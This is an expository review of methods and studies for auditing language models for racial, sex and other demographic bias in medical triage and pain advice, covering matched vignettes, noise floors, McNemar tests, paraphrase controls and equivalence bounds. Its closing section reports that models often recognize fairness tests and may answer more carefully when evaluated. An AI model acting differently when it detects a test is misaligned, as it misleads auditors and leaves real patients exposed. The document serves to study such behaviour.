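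In 2012, David Neumark published a method to correct for the difference in spread between groups. A better résumé raises the chance of a callback less in the group with the wider spread, so researchers who vary résumé quality can estimate the two spreads and adjust for them. Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied it, and their data still showed discrimination against Black applicants when Neumark applied his method. The method assumes that employers value the same credentials equally in both groups. That may not hold here, because better résumés raised callbacks by 2.3 percentage points for White applicants and only 0.5 for Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers may pay less attention to what is on a Black applicant's résumé, which would violate the assumption.

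Testers who know the purpose of a study may also behave or report differently. In one employment study, the testers' first day of training included an introduction to discrimination. Someone who expects a cold reception may be stiffer, and may remember a neutral remark as rude. Leech and colleagues limited this effect with scripts, near-verbatim notes, a supervisor who listened to half the calls, and a coder who did not know the topic. Studies that send résumés instead of testers avoid most of this problem.

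Names can also confuse race with class, since Lakisha may suggest a poorer family as well as a Black one. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. Kugelmass's design is stronger on this point because it varied class and race separately. A study with only working-class callers would have found no racial gap in offers.

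In 2019, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to the idea behind all these tests, that race is a trait one could switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. In her view, race is a social category made up partly of the things researchers try to hold fixed, such as neighborhood, schooling and how others respond, so there is no effect of race alone for a test to isolate. Deciding what to hold fixed involves a judgment about what race is and what fair treatment requires. In the housing study, for example, the minority testers had higher incomes than the average minority household in most of the cities, so the study measured how agents treat a fairly unusual group of people.

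Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had proposed a more practical approach in 2016. They describe race as a bundle of elements, including skin color, dialect, name, religion and social status, some of which researchers can vary. A test can then estimate the effect of one element, or of a cue that makes people think of the whole bundle. This seems a reasonable reply as long as the conclusion is limited to the element or cue tested. Leech and colleagues could measure what happened when a caller gave a different name, but they did not measure the effect of being Black. Deciding whether such an effect is unfair still requires the kind of argument Kohler-Hausmann asks for.

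### When the party tested is a model

A human agent remembers the first tester, so Kugelmass waited a month between testers, and both telephone studies that used pairs varied their scripts. Even so, Leech and colleagues found that the script and the order of the calls affected how often staff asked a question before answering. An auditor who controls a model's version and stored memory can start User A's and User B's conversations from the same state, so neither conversation can affect the other. The auditor can also send the same message with only the dialect changed, which removes the differences in voice, looks and confidence between testers.

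One pair of visits can't show whether a particular human agent discriminates, because any difference in treatment may be due to chance, and a hundred pairs would make most agents suspicious. Researchers can run thousands of pairs on a model, but the result applies to that model and may not hold for its successor.

Writing the user's messages in advance removes the influence of testers' expectations. That influence can return if a person, or another model playing the patient, improvises the replies, because User A may then become more hesitant or more insistent than User B.

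Unequal variance may still be a problem. A model has to estimate what User A has not said, and its estimates may vary more for one dialect than for the other. If every test case is equally severe, that difference alone could produce a gap in either direction, so the auditor needs mild, borderline and severe versions of the chest pain.

Rerunning a model does not separate race from class, because a model may infer both from a name or dialect, as people do. A later section covers measurements of how models interpret such cues. Rerunning also does not answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection. If the model sends User B to the emergency department more often than User A, the auditor has found that writing in African American English affects that model's advice about chest pain. A Black user who writes in standard English may get different treatment, which the auditor would have to test separately.

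## Medical vignette tests given to language models in one prompt

Most researchers who test medical models for bias give them matched vignettes, much as Schulman and colleagues gave filmed cases to doctors. Each case contains all the facts the decision requires, and only a phrase such as "a 38-year-old Black woman" changes between copies. The model reads each copy in a new conversation and must answer in a fixed form, such as an urgency level from 1 to 5. Because of the low cost, samples can be far larger than in studies of doctors. For their study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services.

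Researchers also have to choose what to compare each answer with. Some use a copy of the case that mentions no group, and others use a copy about a White man or a patient of the opposite sex. Suppose a model suggests a psychiatric assessment whenever a prompt mentions sexuality. Its answers about a gay patient would differ greatly from its answers to the unlabeled copy, but not from its answers about a patient described as straight.

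### Studies that found differences

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version with no demographic details except age, and 23 versions with a label such as Black, high-income, unhoused or bisexual. For every version, the models answered four multiple-choice questions: how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. Mahmud Omar also led the review of 24 studies described earlier.

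The labels made little difference on the first three questions. Across all nine models, patients labeled Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender scored 0.015 to 0.018 higher for urgency than unlabeled patients, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also recommended more advanced tests for high-income patients and fewer tests for low-income patients, which would put poorer patients at a disadvantage if they needed them.

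The labels had a much larger effect on mental health referrals. With Qwen-2-72B, the share of patients referred differed from the unlabeled share by an average of 25 percentage points across the groups. With GPT-4o the average was 22 points, but with Gemma-2-9B it was only 2. Unhoused, gay, bisexual and transgender patients got the most extra referrals. Two doctors reviewed cases in which most of the models had changed their answers, such as a 60-year-old with a fever and a cough, and saw no clinical reason for a referral. In four of the five examples the researchers printed, the label "heterosexual" also triggered a referral. These cases aren't typical, but they suggest that mentioning any sexual orientation caused part of the effect.

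*Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* In the study's most quoted result, models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups at six to seven times the baseline rate, but accounts of the baseline conflict. TechTarget describes the baseline as the clinically indicated rate, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes it as the rate for other groups. TechTarget's account is more likely, because UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* also describes a comparison with what doctors would recommend. The 2024 preprint compared labeled patients with unlabeled ones and reported increases of about 32% for LGBTQIA+ patients and 41% for unhoused patients, apparently in percentage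 points.

Only a comparison with unlabeled patients isolates the effect of a demographic label. Suppose doctors would refer 10 patients in 100, and a model refers 35 when the prompt doesn't mention their sexuality and 67 when it calls them bisexual. The model refers bisexual patients 6.7 times as often as doctors would, but only 1.9 times as often as it refers unlabeled patients. Of the 57 unnecessary referrals, 25 would have happened without the label.

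In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern when they tested ten models on 100 stomach and bowel cases. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for unlabeled patients, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If a model referred 30% of unlabeled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean it referred 41% of Black unhoused patients. The two teams overlap and used much the same method, so this study is only a partly independent check.

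*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how a patient's sex affects triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, when language models do it. Young and Matthews took 9,346 cases with real symptoms, vital signs and medicines from the records of a Boston emergency department and added invented first names. They then made a copy of each case, changing the patient's sex and giving the patient a matching name. Five models rated the urgency of both versions on the five-level scale that US emergency departments commonly use.

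When the two copies get different levels, one of them must be the less urgent. The flip rates and ratios in *EQUITRIAGE* are therefore enough to work out the directional difference:

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 |
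| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 |

DeepSeek and Gemini rated women as less urgent more often than they did men, and Nemotron did the reverse by a small margin. The differences for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance. Nemotron's flip rate was almost four times Gemini's, but its directional difference was about the same size. An earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, cited in *EQUITRIAGE*, found that a model gave lower-severity ratings about 2.1% more often when it read the patient as female.

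The gap was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Some difference might have a clinical basis, because heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age, and nobody knows how a nurse would have rated the invented copies. Still, a ratio of nine to one is hard to defend when both patients in a pair have the same vital signs and history.

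Both copies of a case kept the patient's original race, so the study could measure whether the sex difference varied by race, but not the effect of race. DeepSeek's ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 2.79 for Hispanic patients, 2.47 for Asian patients, 2.14 for White patients and 1.92 for Black patients. Some of these ratios rest on few flips, since Asian patients made up about 4% of the source records. The differences by age were larger. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64, and 2.13 for those over 65. When humans treat heart attacks, by contrast, women's excess death rate is highest among younger patients. An auditor who tested Gemini only with younger patients would have found no bias against women.

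Comparing the two copies also revealed bias that ordinary records would not have shown. DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women of the five models, yet it looked as good as any of them on a common measure of fairness, which compares how often the hospital had admitted men and women whom the model put at the same level. Those rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Young and Matthews also removed the name, age and sex from both copies. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00, which supports the view that these details caused the difference. The flip rate stayed at 11.9% even though the two copies were now essentially identical. Much of it therefore came from the model's own instability, which a later section covers. Telling the models to ignore demographics barely changed DeepSeek's ratio, and the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano rose to 34% and 38%.

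### Studies that found little or nothing

Six months later, a study of pain treatment by the same two researchers found almost no differences between demographic groups. The first part gave four small open models six cases, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, as indicated by either a label or only a name. The model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The second part tested 17 models, some with more than one setting (such as reasoning on or off), for 24 configurations in total. It added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set of vignettes that a clinical expert wrote to test for bias in pain treatment.

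In the second part, Young and Matthews compared each group with White men on the same cases, making 1,386 comparisons. With so many, some differences would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant. Six differences did remain significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all of them favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men.

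Young and Matthews used an equivalence test to distinguish between finding no difference because the groups were treated equally and finding none because the study was too small. They chose a margin too small to matter much and checked whether the whole confidence interval for each difference fell within it. For pain ratings, the margin was one point out of ten, half of what doctors usually count as an important change. All 574 differences in the second part passed. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 would have passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that these models rated the groups' pain almost equally on this task.

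The opioid results are weaker. In the first part, the margin was 10 percentage points and no model passed. The intervals extended as far as 25 points fewer opioid recommendations than for White men and 20 points more. This test could therefore have missed an 11-point gap like the one Chen and colleagues found between men and women in an emergency department. The researchers detected no difference, but they did not show that the models treated everyone alike. The 50 Q-Pain cases narrowed the range. In those cases, 229 of 238 differences in offering an opioid passed the 10-point margin, but only 170 would have passed a 5-point margin.

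Even the near-equality in pain ratings partly reflects how the test worked. In the first part, the clinical case explained 86% to 100% of the variation in ratings, and Llama 3.2 3B gave each case one fixed rating, whoever the patient was. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so the test couldn't detect bias in how they judged pain. The Q-Pain cases have a related weakness. The expert's answer to all 50 is to offer the opioid at the low dose, so the cases can't show whether a model is quicker to refuse one group when the decision is doubtful.

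Recommendations differed much more between models than between patients. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers about White men, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. When Young and Matthews ran a higher-precision copy of the same Gemma model through a commercial service, its high-dose recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both have the same name.

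Another group, led by Cameron Young, reported a similar null result for GPT-4 and Gemini. They gave the models 40 real pain cases in every combination of race and sex, and found that neither affected pain ratings or opioid recommendations. But as Young and Matthews point out, the group did not report how large a difference had to be for them to detect it.

### How sensitive doctors are to the same changes

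Doctors might also change their recommendations when a patient's sex changes, so a model's sensitivity is easier to judge when compared with theirs. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to five models and ten physicians. They used GPT-4o, one of the five models, to swap or remove the patient's gender in the cases. For each version, the doctor or model decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version as correct.

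The physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the three decisions when the gender was changed or removed. Among the models, Llama-3.3-70B lost an average of 2.2 points, MedGemma-27B 3.3, GPT-4o 3.4, Qwen2.5-32B 10.4 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 15.0. The scoring probably made the physicians look slightly more sensitive to these changes than they were, because each physician's answers on the original versions counted toward the majority that defined the right answer, which raised their baseline score.

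These losses measure how much the answers changed, not which sex received worse answers. Gender may not be the cause, since removing the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as swapping it, as one would expect if the rewriting itself caused the losses. On whether the patient should see a clinician, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 89.6% after a swap and to 88.1% after removal.

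The researchers also made some patients' messages more emotional or more hesitant. They looked only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after a gender or tone edit. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. An auditor therefore has to match how worried User A and User B sound, as well as how assertive they are.

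### Why the results disagree

The positive and null results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mostly examined different questions about different groups. Omar and colleagues' large effects were in mental health referrals for unhoused, gay, bisexual and transgender patients. Young and Matthews tested none of these groups in their pain study and did not ask about mental health. Both studies found slight shifts toward more care for Black patients. In Jarrett and colleagues' triage study, which Young and Matthews cite, information about homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use similarly led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but information about race, language or insurance did not.

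One possible reason is that developers have trained models to be more careful about race than about housing, although none of these studies tested that. Another is that housing can matter to the decision, since a person with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed for longer. That could justify some of the extra admissions that Omar and colleagues found for unhoused patients, but not a psychiatric assessment for a cough. Effects may also depend on combinations of traits, such as being both poor and from a minority. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, could detect this because it tested 19 cases in all 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance.

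Sex remains a real point of tension, since two models rated women as less urgent in *EQUITRIAGE* but the pain study found no consistent difference between women and men. Sample size could account for some of this. With N matched pairs and one answer to each copy, the standard error of the directional difference is roughly:

√(flip rate / N)

With DeepSeek's flip rate of 12%, the standard error of the directional difference is 0.4 percentage points for 9,346 pairs but 4.9 points for 50. DeepSeek's difference of 4.4 points was therefore obvious in the triage study, but would have been too small to distinguish from chance in a study with 50 cases. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error, so detecting a 4.4-point difference that reliably would take around 490 pairs. Young and Matthews ran each Q-Pain case several times, which reduces the random part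 of the error but does not make up for having only 50 cases.

Testing many comparisons can also produce false positives. Omar and colleagues' preprint compared 23 groups with unlabeled patients on four questions in nine models, which makes 828 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 41 of these would look significant even if the labels had no effect. Chance can't explain gaps of 25 points, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the patterns in the published version persisted after correction for multiple tests.

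The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Q-Pain tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on its cases in 2021 and found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and sex. Those models predate training to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Young and Matthews used the same cases in November 2026 and found no difference that remained significant after the study-wide correction. The prompts and analysis had changed too, but newer models have probably improved on this task.

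| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Pain | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 2019–2020 |
| Omar and colleagues (preprint) | GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families | 2024 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B | 2024–2025 |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4.1-Nano, Mistral-Small-3.2, Nemotron-3-Super | 2025–2026 |
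| Young and Matthews (pain) | 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam | 2024–October 2026 |

However, the models' ages don't fully explain the differences in results. GPT-4 is older than any model in Omar and colleagues' preprint, yet Cameron Young's group found no effect of race or sex on its pain decisions. DeepSeek-V3.1 is newer than all of these models, yet it rated women's cases as less urgent. GPT-4o, which appears in two of the studies, is now more than two years old, and many of the other models are small or cheap. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so users of those models can't assume that either the biases or the null results apply to them.

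These studies give little support to some researchers' suspicion that an explicit label such as "Black man" makes a model answer more cautiously and so hides a bias that an indirect cue would reveal. Omar and colleagues used explicit labels and still found large differences. Young and Matthews replaced the labels with names and found no hidden disadvantage for Black or Hispanic patients. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of that difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. A study that used only that name for White men might have reported a racial bias. However, none of these studies tested dialect, another indirect cue and the one that separates User A from User B.

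The answer format may also help explain the null results, because a model that has to reply with a number and one sentence has little room to show bias. But it can't be the whole reason, since Omar and colleagues found large differences using multiple-choice questions, which also restrict the answer.

Free text can reveal things that a fixed form can't. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* reports that GPT-3.5, when writing medical reports, invented a safari trip in South Africa for Black male patients. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave ten psychiatric cases to four models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American, but their diagnoses showed little bias, so a study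 that recorded only diagnoses would have missed most of the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only ten cases and judged qualitatively which treatments were worse.

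## Telling a group difference from noise and test effects

When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from both copies of their triage cases, DeepSeek still gave different answers in about 12% of pairs. A 12% flip rate between User A and User B might therefore be unrelated to dialect. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, trivial changes in wording affect their answers, and the way a test presents its cases can affect the result. An auditor has to measure these effects or design the test to remove them.

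### How often a model disagrees with itself

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different decisions. The noise floor is how often the decision changes between such reruns. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for a medical agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. The agent rated a patient's urgency, ordered tests, read the results, decided about admission and intensive care, chose painkillers and wrote up the case. In a pilot, it read the same case with signs of heart damage twice and recommended intensive care only once.

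In the main study, the agent worked through each of 16 invented cases ten times. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and comparing each pair on six yes-or-no decisions gave 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

| Decision | Noise floor | Cases needed for 25 expected flips |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2% | 1,125 |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 1,000 |
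| Refer the patient | 7.5% | 333 |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% | 327 |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 176 |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 140 |
| All six together | 8.7% | 289 |

The researchers gave the agent no criteria for the noisiest decision, caution with controlled substances, so it may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. The rates are also rough, with a 95% interval of 0% to 6.7% for intensive care. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the noise came from the other 21.

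The floor also varied between models, from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The models with the lowest and highest floors were almost the same size, at about 4 billion parameters. An auditor therefore can't reuse a floor measured in someone else's study.

Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero removes much of the noise. Three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer then gave identical results on repeated runs, and the fourth gave different results in 2.7% of comparisons. For a model on a commercial service, the rate was still 2.3%. One likely reason is that rounding varies slightly with the other requests the server is handling at the same time.

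If users get the model at a higher temperature, an audit at temperature zero tests different behavior. Suppose User A's dialect lowers the chance of an emergency referral from 51% to 49%. At temperature zero, the model would pick the likelier answer each time, so this small shift would change the answer in every pair, while a much larger drop, from 90% to 60%, would change none.

### Testing the direction of the flips

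It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. The arithmetic shows why this fails. Let p be the probability that the model sends User B to the emergency department, and q the probability that it sends User A. Rerunning User B's prompt gives a noise floor of 2p(1 − p), and rerunning User A's gives 2q(1 − q). The expected flip rate between the two users is:

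p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

Because the difference between the users is squared, a gap of 10 percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. The result is even more misleading if the auditor has measured only one user's floor. Suppose the model sends User B to the emergency department 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and User A 90% of the time (q = 0.9). User B's floor is then 48% and User A's is 18%. The flip rate between them is 42%, which is lower than User B's floor despite the 30-point gap.

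McNemar's test avoids this problem by using the direction of each flip. It ignores pairs in which both users got the same answer. If the group makes no difference, each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. The test is valid with a single run of each copy.

The table shows three possible results for 289 matched pairs. Each has 25 flips, which gives the same flip rate as the agent's overall noise floor.

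| Only User B sent to emergency | Only User A sent to emergency | Flip rate | Directional difference | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 8.7% | 0.3 points | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7 | 8.7% | 3.8 points | 0.04 |
| 22 | 3 | 8.7% | 6.6 points | 0.0002 |

The noise floor is still useful for planning how many cases to run. Bellibatlu and colleagues use 25 flips as an illustrative target. If the group has no effect, N cases should produce N × floor flips, so reaching 25 flips takes 25 / floor cases. That is about 140 cases for the noisiest decision (25 / 0.179) and 1,125 for the quietest.

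This rule sets the number of flips, but the smallest bias an audit can detect also depends on the number of cases. With 25 flips, the split has to be at least 18 to 7 to reach the usual 5% threshold, a difference of 11 pairs. That is 7.9 percentage points with 140 cases but 1 point with 1,125. To find a 5-point difference, an auditor may need fewer than 1,125 cases for intensive care referrals but needs far more than 140 for the noisiest decision.

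Bellibatlu and colleagues also simulated the power of McNemar's test, the probability that it detects a real effect. When the group raised the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points in every case, the test detected the effect 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When the group raised the chance by 10 points in half the cases and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the test found a difference only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. An auditor who suspects that a model underrates chest pain in women and abdominal pain in men should therefore plan to test the two complaints separately.

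### Comparing more than two groups

Noise is easier to mistake for bias when an audit compares several groups at once. Audits often summarize their results as the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the groups receive for the same case. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that this gap will usually look too large when compared with the difference between two reruns, because the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart when there are more scores. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is 2.25 times the expected gap between two, even if the groups are treated identically. In an earlier draft, the researchers had found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity.

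Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. Suppose a model answers yes to a case 10% of the time, whatever the patient's group. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶). The remedy is to compare a gap among six groups with a gap among six reruns.

AgentFairBench consists of invented hiring, lending and triage cases. Each case has six names, one for each combination of sex and racial group (White, Black or Hispanic). Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models. To test for a consistent group difference, they shuffled the group labels within each case 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups' average scores were as far apart as the real ones.

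They ran this test on 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. To correct for the number of tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Four combinations remained significant, all in hiring. In each, White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers changed which results to include after seeing the data. Their original rule would have left six significant combinations, and a more cautious correction would have left three.

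In two other combinations, the scores within each case differed by more than noise could explain, but no group did consistently better. These differences are like flips that cancel out, and reporting only the gaps would have made them the main findings.

No triage result survived, but this is weak evidence about medical advice. The models mostly gave the same answer whatever the name, leaving little room for a flip, and a clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage assigns priority rather than accepting or rejecting patients. The sample was also small, usually 12 cases with three runs each. Simulations suggest that a test of this size would detect a shift half as large as the run-to-run noise only 48% of the time, compared with 97% for 36 cases.

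### Separating the group from the wording

Even a difference in a consistent direction doesn't prove that the group caused it. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody can change a patient's sex in a prompt without also changing the text. A tester can write "female", swap the pronouns or use a woman's name, and each edit may affect the model in ways unrelated to sex. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment, because it combines the attribute being studied with the wording that conveys it. "The effect of the patient's sex" may then depend on which edit the tester chose, so it is not one well-defined quantity.

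They propose a paraphrase control, a rewording that keeps the meaning and changes about as much text as the demographic edit. One of their cases is a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her sex changes a single token, the unit of text a model reads, so the control changes a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one. Matching the amount of changed text matters because one model's flip rate on whether patients could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as harmless rewording increased from 5% to 60% of the tokens.

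The comparison described earlier, in which 14.9% of cases flipped after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, came from the smaller of two DeepSeek-R1 models. The larger one flipped in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, so the study does not show that models are unaffected by gender.

Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style affected models more than they affected human experts. The reanalysis ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three decisions, five measures of change and two Llama models. Only five tests showed a significant difference from the paraphrase control. All five involved the smaller model and the addition of "colorful" language such as exclamations, and none involved changing or removing gender. With only 100 cases, though,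 the reanalysis could have missed a modest effect.

Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 exceeded the rerun noise, but only 2 of those also exceeded the paraphrase control. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the drop from 14 to 2.

The control also weakens some of the earliest evidence of bias in medical models. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain experiment on GPT-2, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction. In four of those five, rewording the case also had a significant effect.

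The paraphrase control would be useless if it made every bias disappear, but in the test on professors' and nurses' biographies, the shift away from "professor" described earlier remained clear against it. That test used 4,472 biographies and measured the model's probabilities, including the direction of each shift. In a repeat of the analysis on 1,724 other biographies, the smaller of two models no longer showed a significant excess of flips, but its probabilities still clearly shifted.

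The same result is a reason to doubt one of their null findings. They reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, and found that describing someone as Black instead of White raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of yes by an average of 1.00. They report that the effects of this and 13 other demographic changes were indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing. But their tests compared only the size of the shifts in the model's answers, not their direction. Paraphrases can cause equally large shifts by raising the log-odds for some decisions and lowering them for others, without favoring anyone, so the tests don't rule out a consistent preference.

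A paraphrase control will be harder to write for User A and User B, because changing dialect alters much more than one word. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts at each. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, it closely matched the amount of change in only 43 of 196 cases. Extensive rewriting is also more likely to change the meaning, for example by making a patient sound less sure of the symptoms. Such changes inflate the effect of the control and can hide a real effect of dialect.

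### Effects of the test format

The way a test asks for a decision can also affect the result. Martin Lukk (2026) reported that models deciding on charitable aid favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but put some of them lower when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 cases per field from AgentFairBench, gave them 40 names, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases by priority.

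None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons, which covered race and sex in each field and format, remained significant after correction. List order had a clearer effect. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, about twice the largest demographic difference in standardized terms, although the data can't establish that the order effect was really larger. An audit that always listed the White candidate first could have mistaken this effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran prevented that by putting each race in each position equally often.

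The researchers caught a similar error in one of their follow-up tests, which used a smaller set of hiring requests with reworded instructions. Black applicants appeared to receive a penalty of 0.32 rating points, but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings for the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01 points. An auditor who drops failed or incomplete conversations could unbalance the groups in the same way, and should check that the remaining cases still match.

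### What a null result rules out

Auditors can find out how small a difference their audit can detect by inserting a group difference of known size, called a planted disparity, and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their triage rankings.

| Planted difference, in rank positions | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
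| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected only the two larger planted disparities. The largest penalty in Lukk's rankings was 0.067 positions, so these results do not show that the test could have detected a penalty of that size.

As a simpler check, Morla and colleagues wrote a stand-in program that took 25 points off every score for a Black woman's name, and confirmed that their software reported a disparity. This tests the code but gives little evidence about small biases in a real model. Yang and colleagues tested real models by swapping the patient's sex and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, so it usually detected the edit, even though the edit made little difference to its medical decisions.

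An equivalence bound states what a null result leaves open. It is the largest difference that the data still allow when an audit finds none. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first sample of hiring rankings, the bound for Black applicants compared with White applicants was 0.174 positions, far above the 0.067 in dispute. They then collected five times as many rankings in total, which gave an estimated difference of 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027. The bound is the far end of the 90% confidence interval:

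0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052

This is below 0.067, so they could rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring rankings. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, but had fixed the 0.067 margin before doing so. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage rankings, because the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.13 positions for lending and 0.23 for triage.

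The ratings were more precise. In triage, Black patients scored 0.003 points higher than White patients on the five-point scale, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.021, which is good evidence of near-equality on those 12 cases. In hiring and lending, Black applicants scored about 0.05 points higher. Neither the hiring nor the lending difference remained significant after correction for the 36 comparisons, but four of the five models rated Black applicants higher in hiring, so a slight preference is plausible. Such a preference would also be consistent with the low scores for White men's names in AgentFairBench, although the two studies share many cases, so they are not independent.

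The margin of 0.067 was based on Lukk's results, a sensible choice for testing whether those results would recur. An audit of medical advice should base its margin on harm, because a tiny difference in an average rating may not matter, but one extra missed heart attack per hundred patients would.

### When a model recognizes the test

If a model detects a fairness test, it may behave better than it does with real users. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier work showing that models often detect evaluations, and that prompts resembling a benchmark make them answer more carefully.

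To see how easily models could recognize their tests, researchers compared two kinds of ranking task. The transparent version contained four copies of one application, each with a name from a different racial group. The disguised version contained four applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level. In a new session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked it to explain the purpose in its own words. The models called the transparent version a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and the disguised version only 2%.

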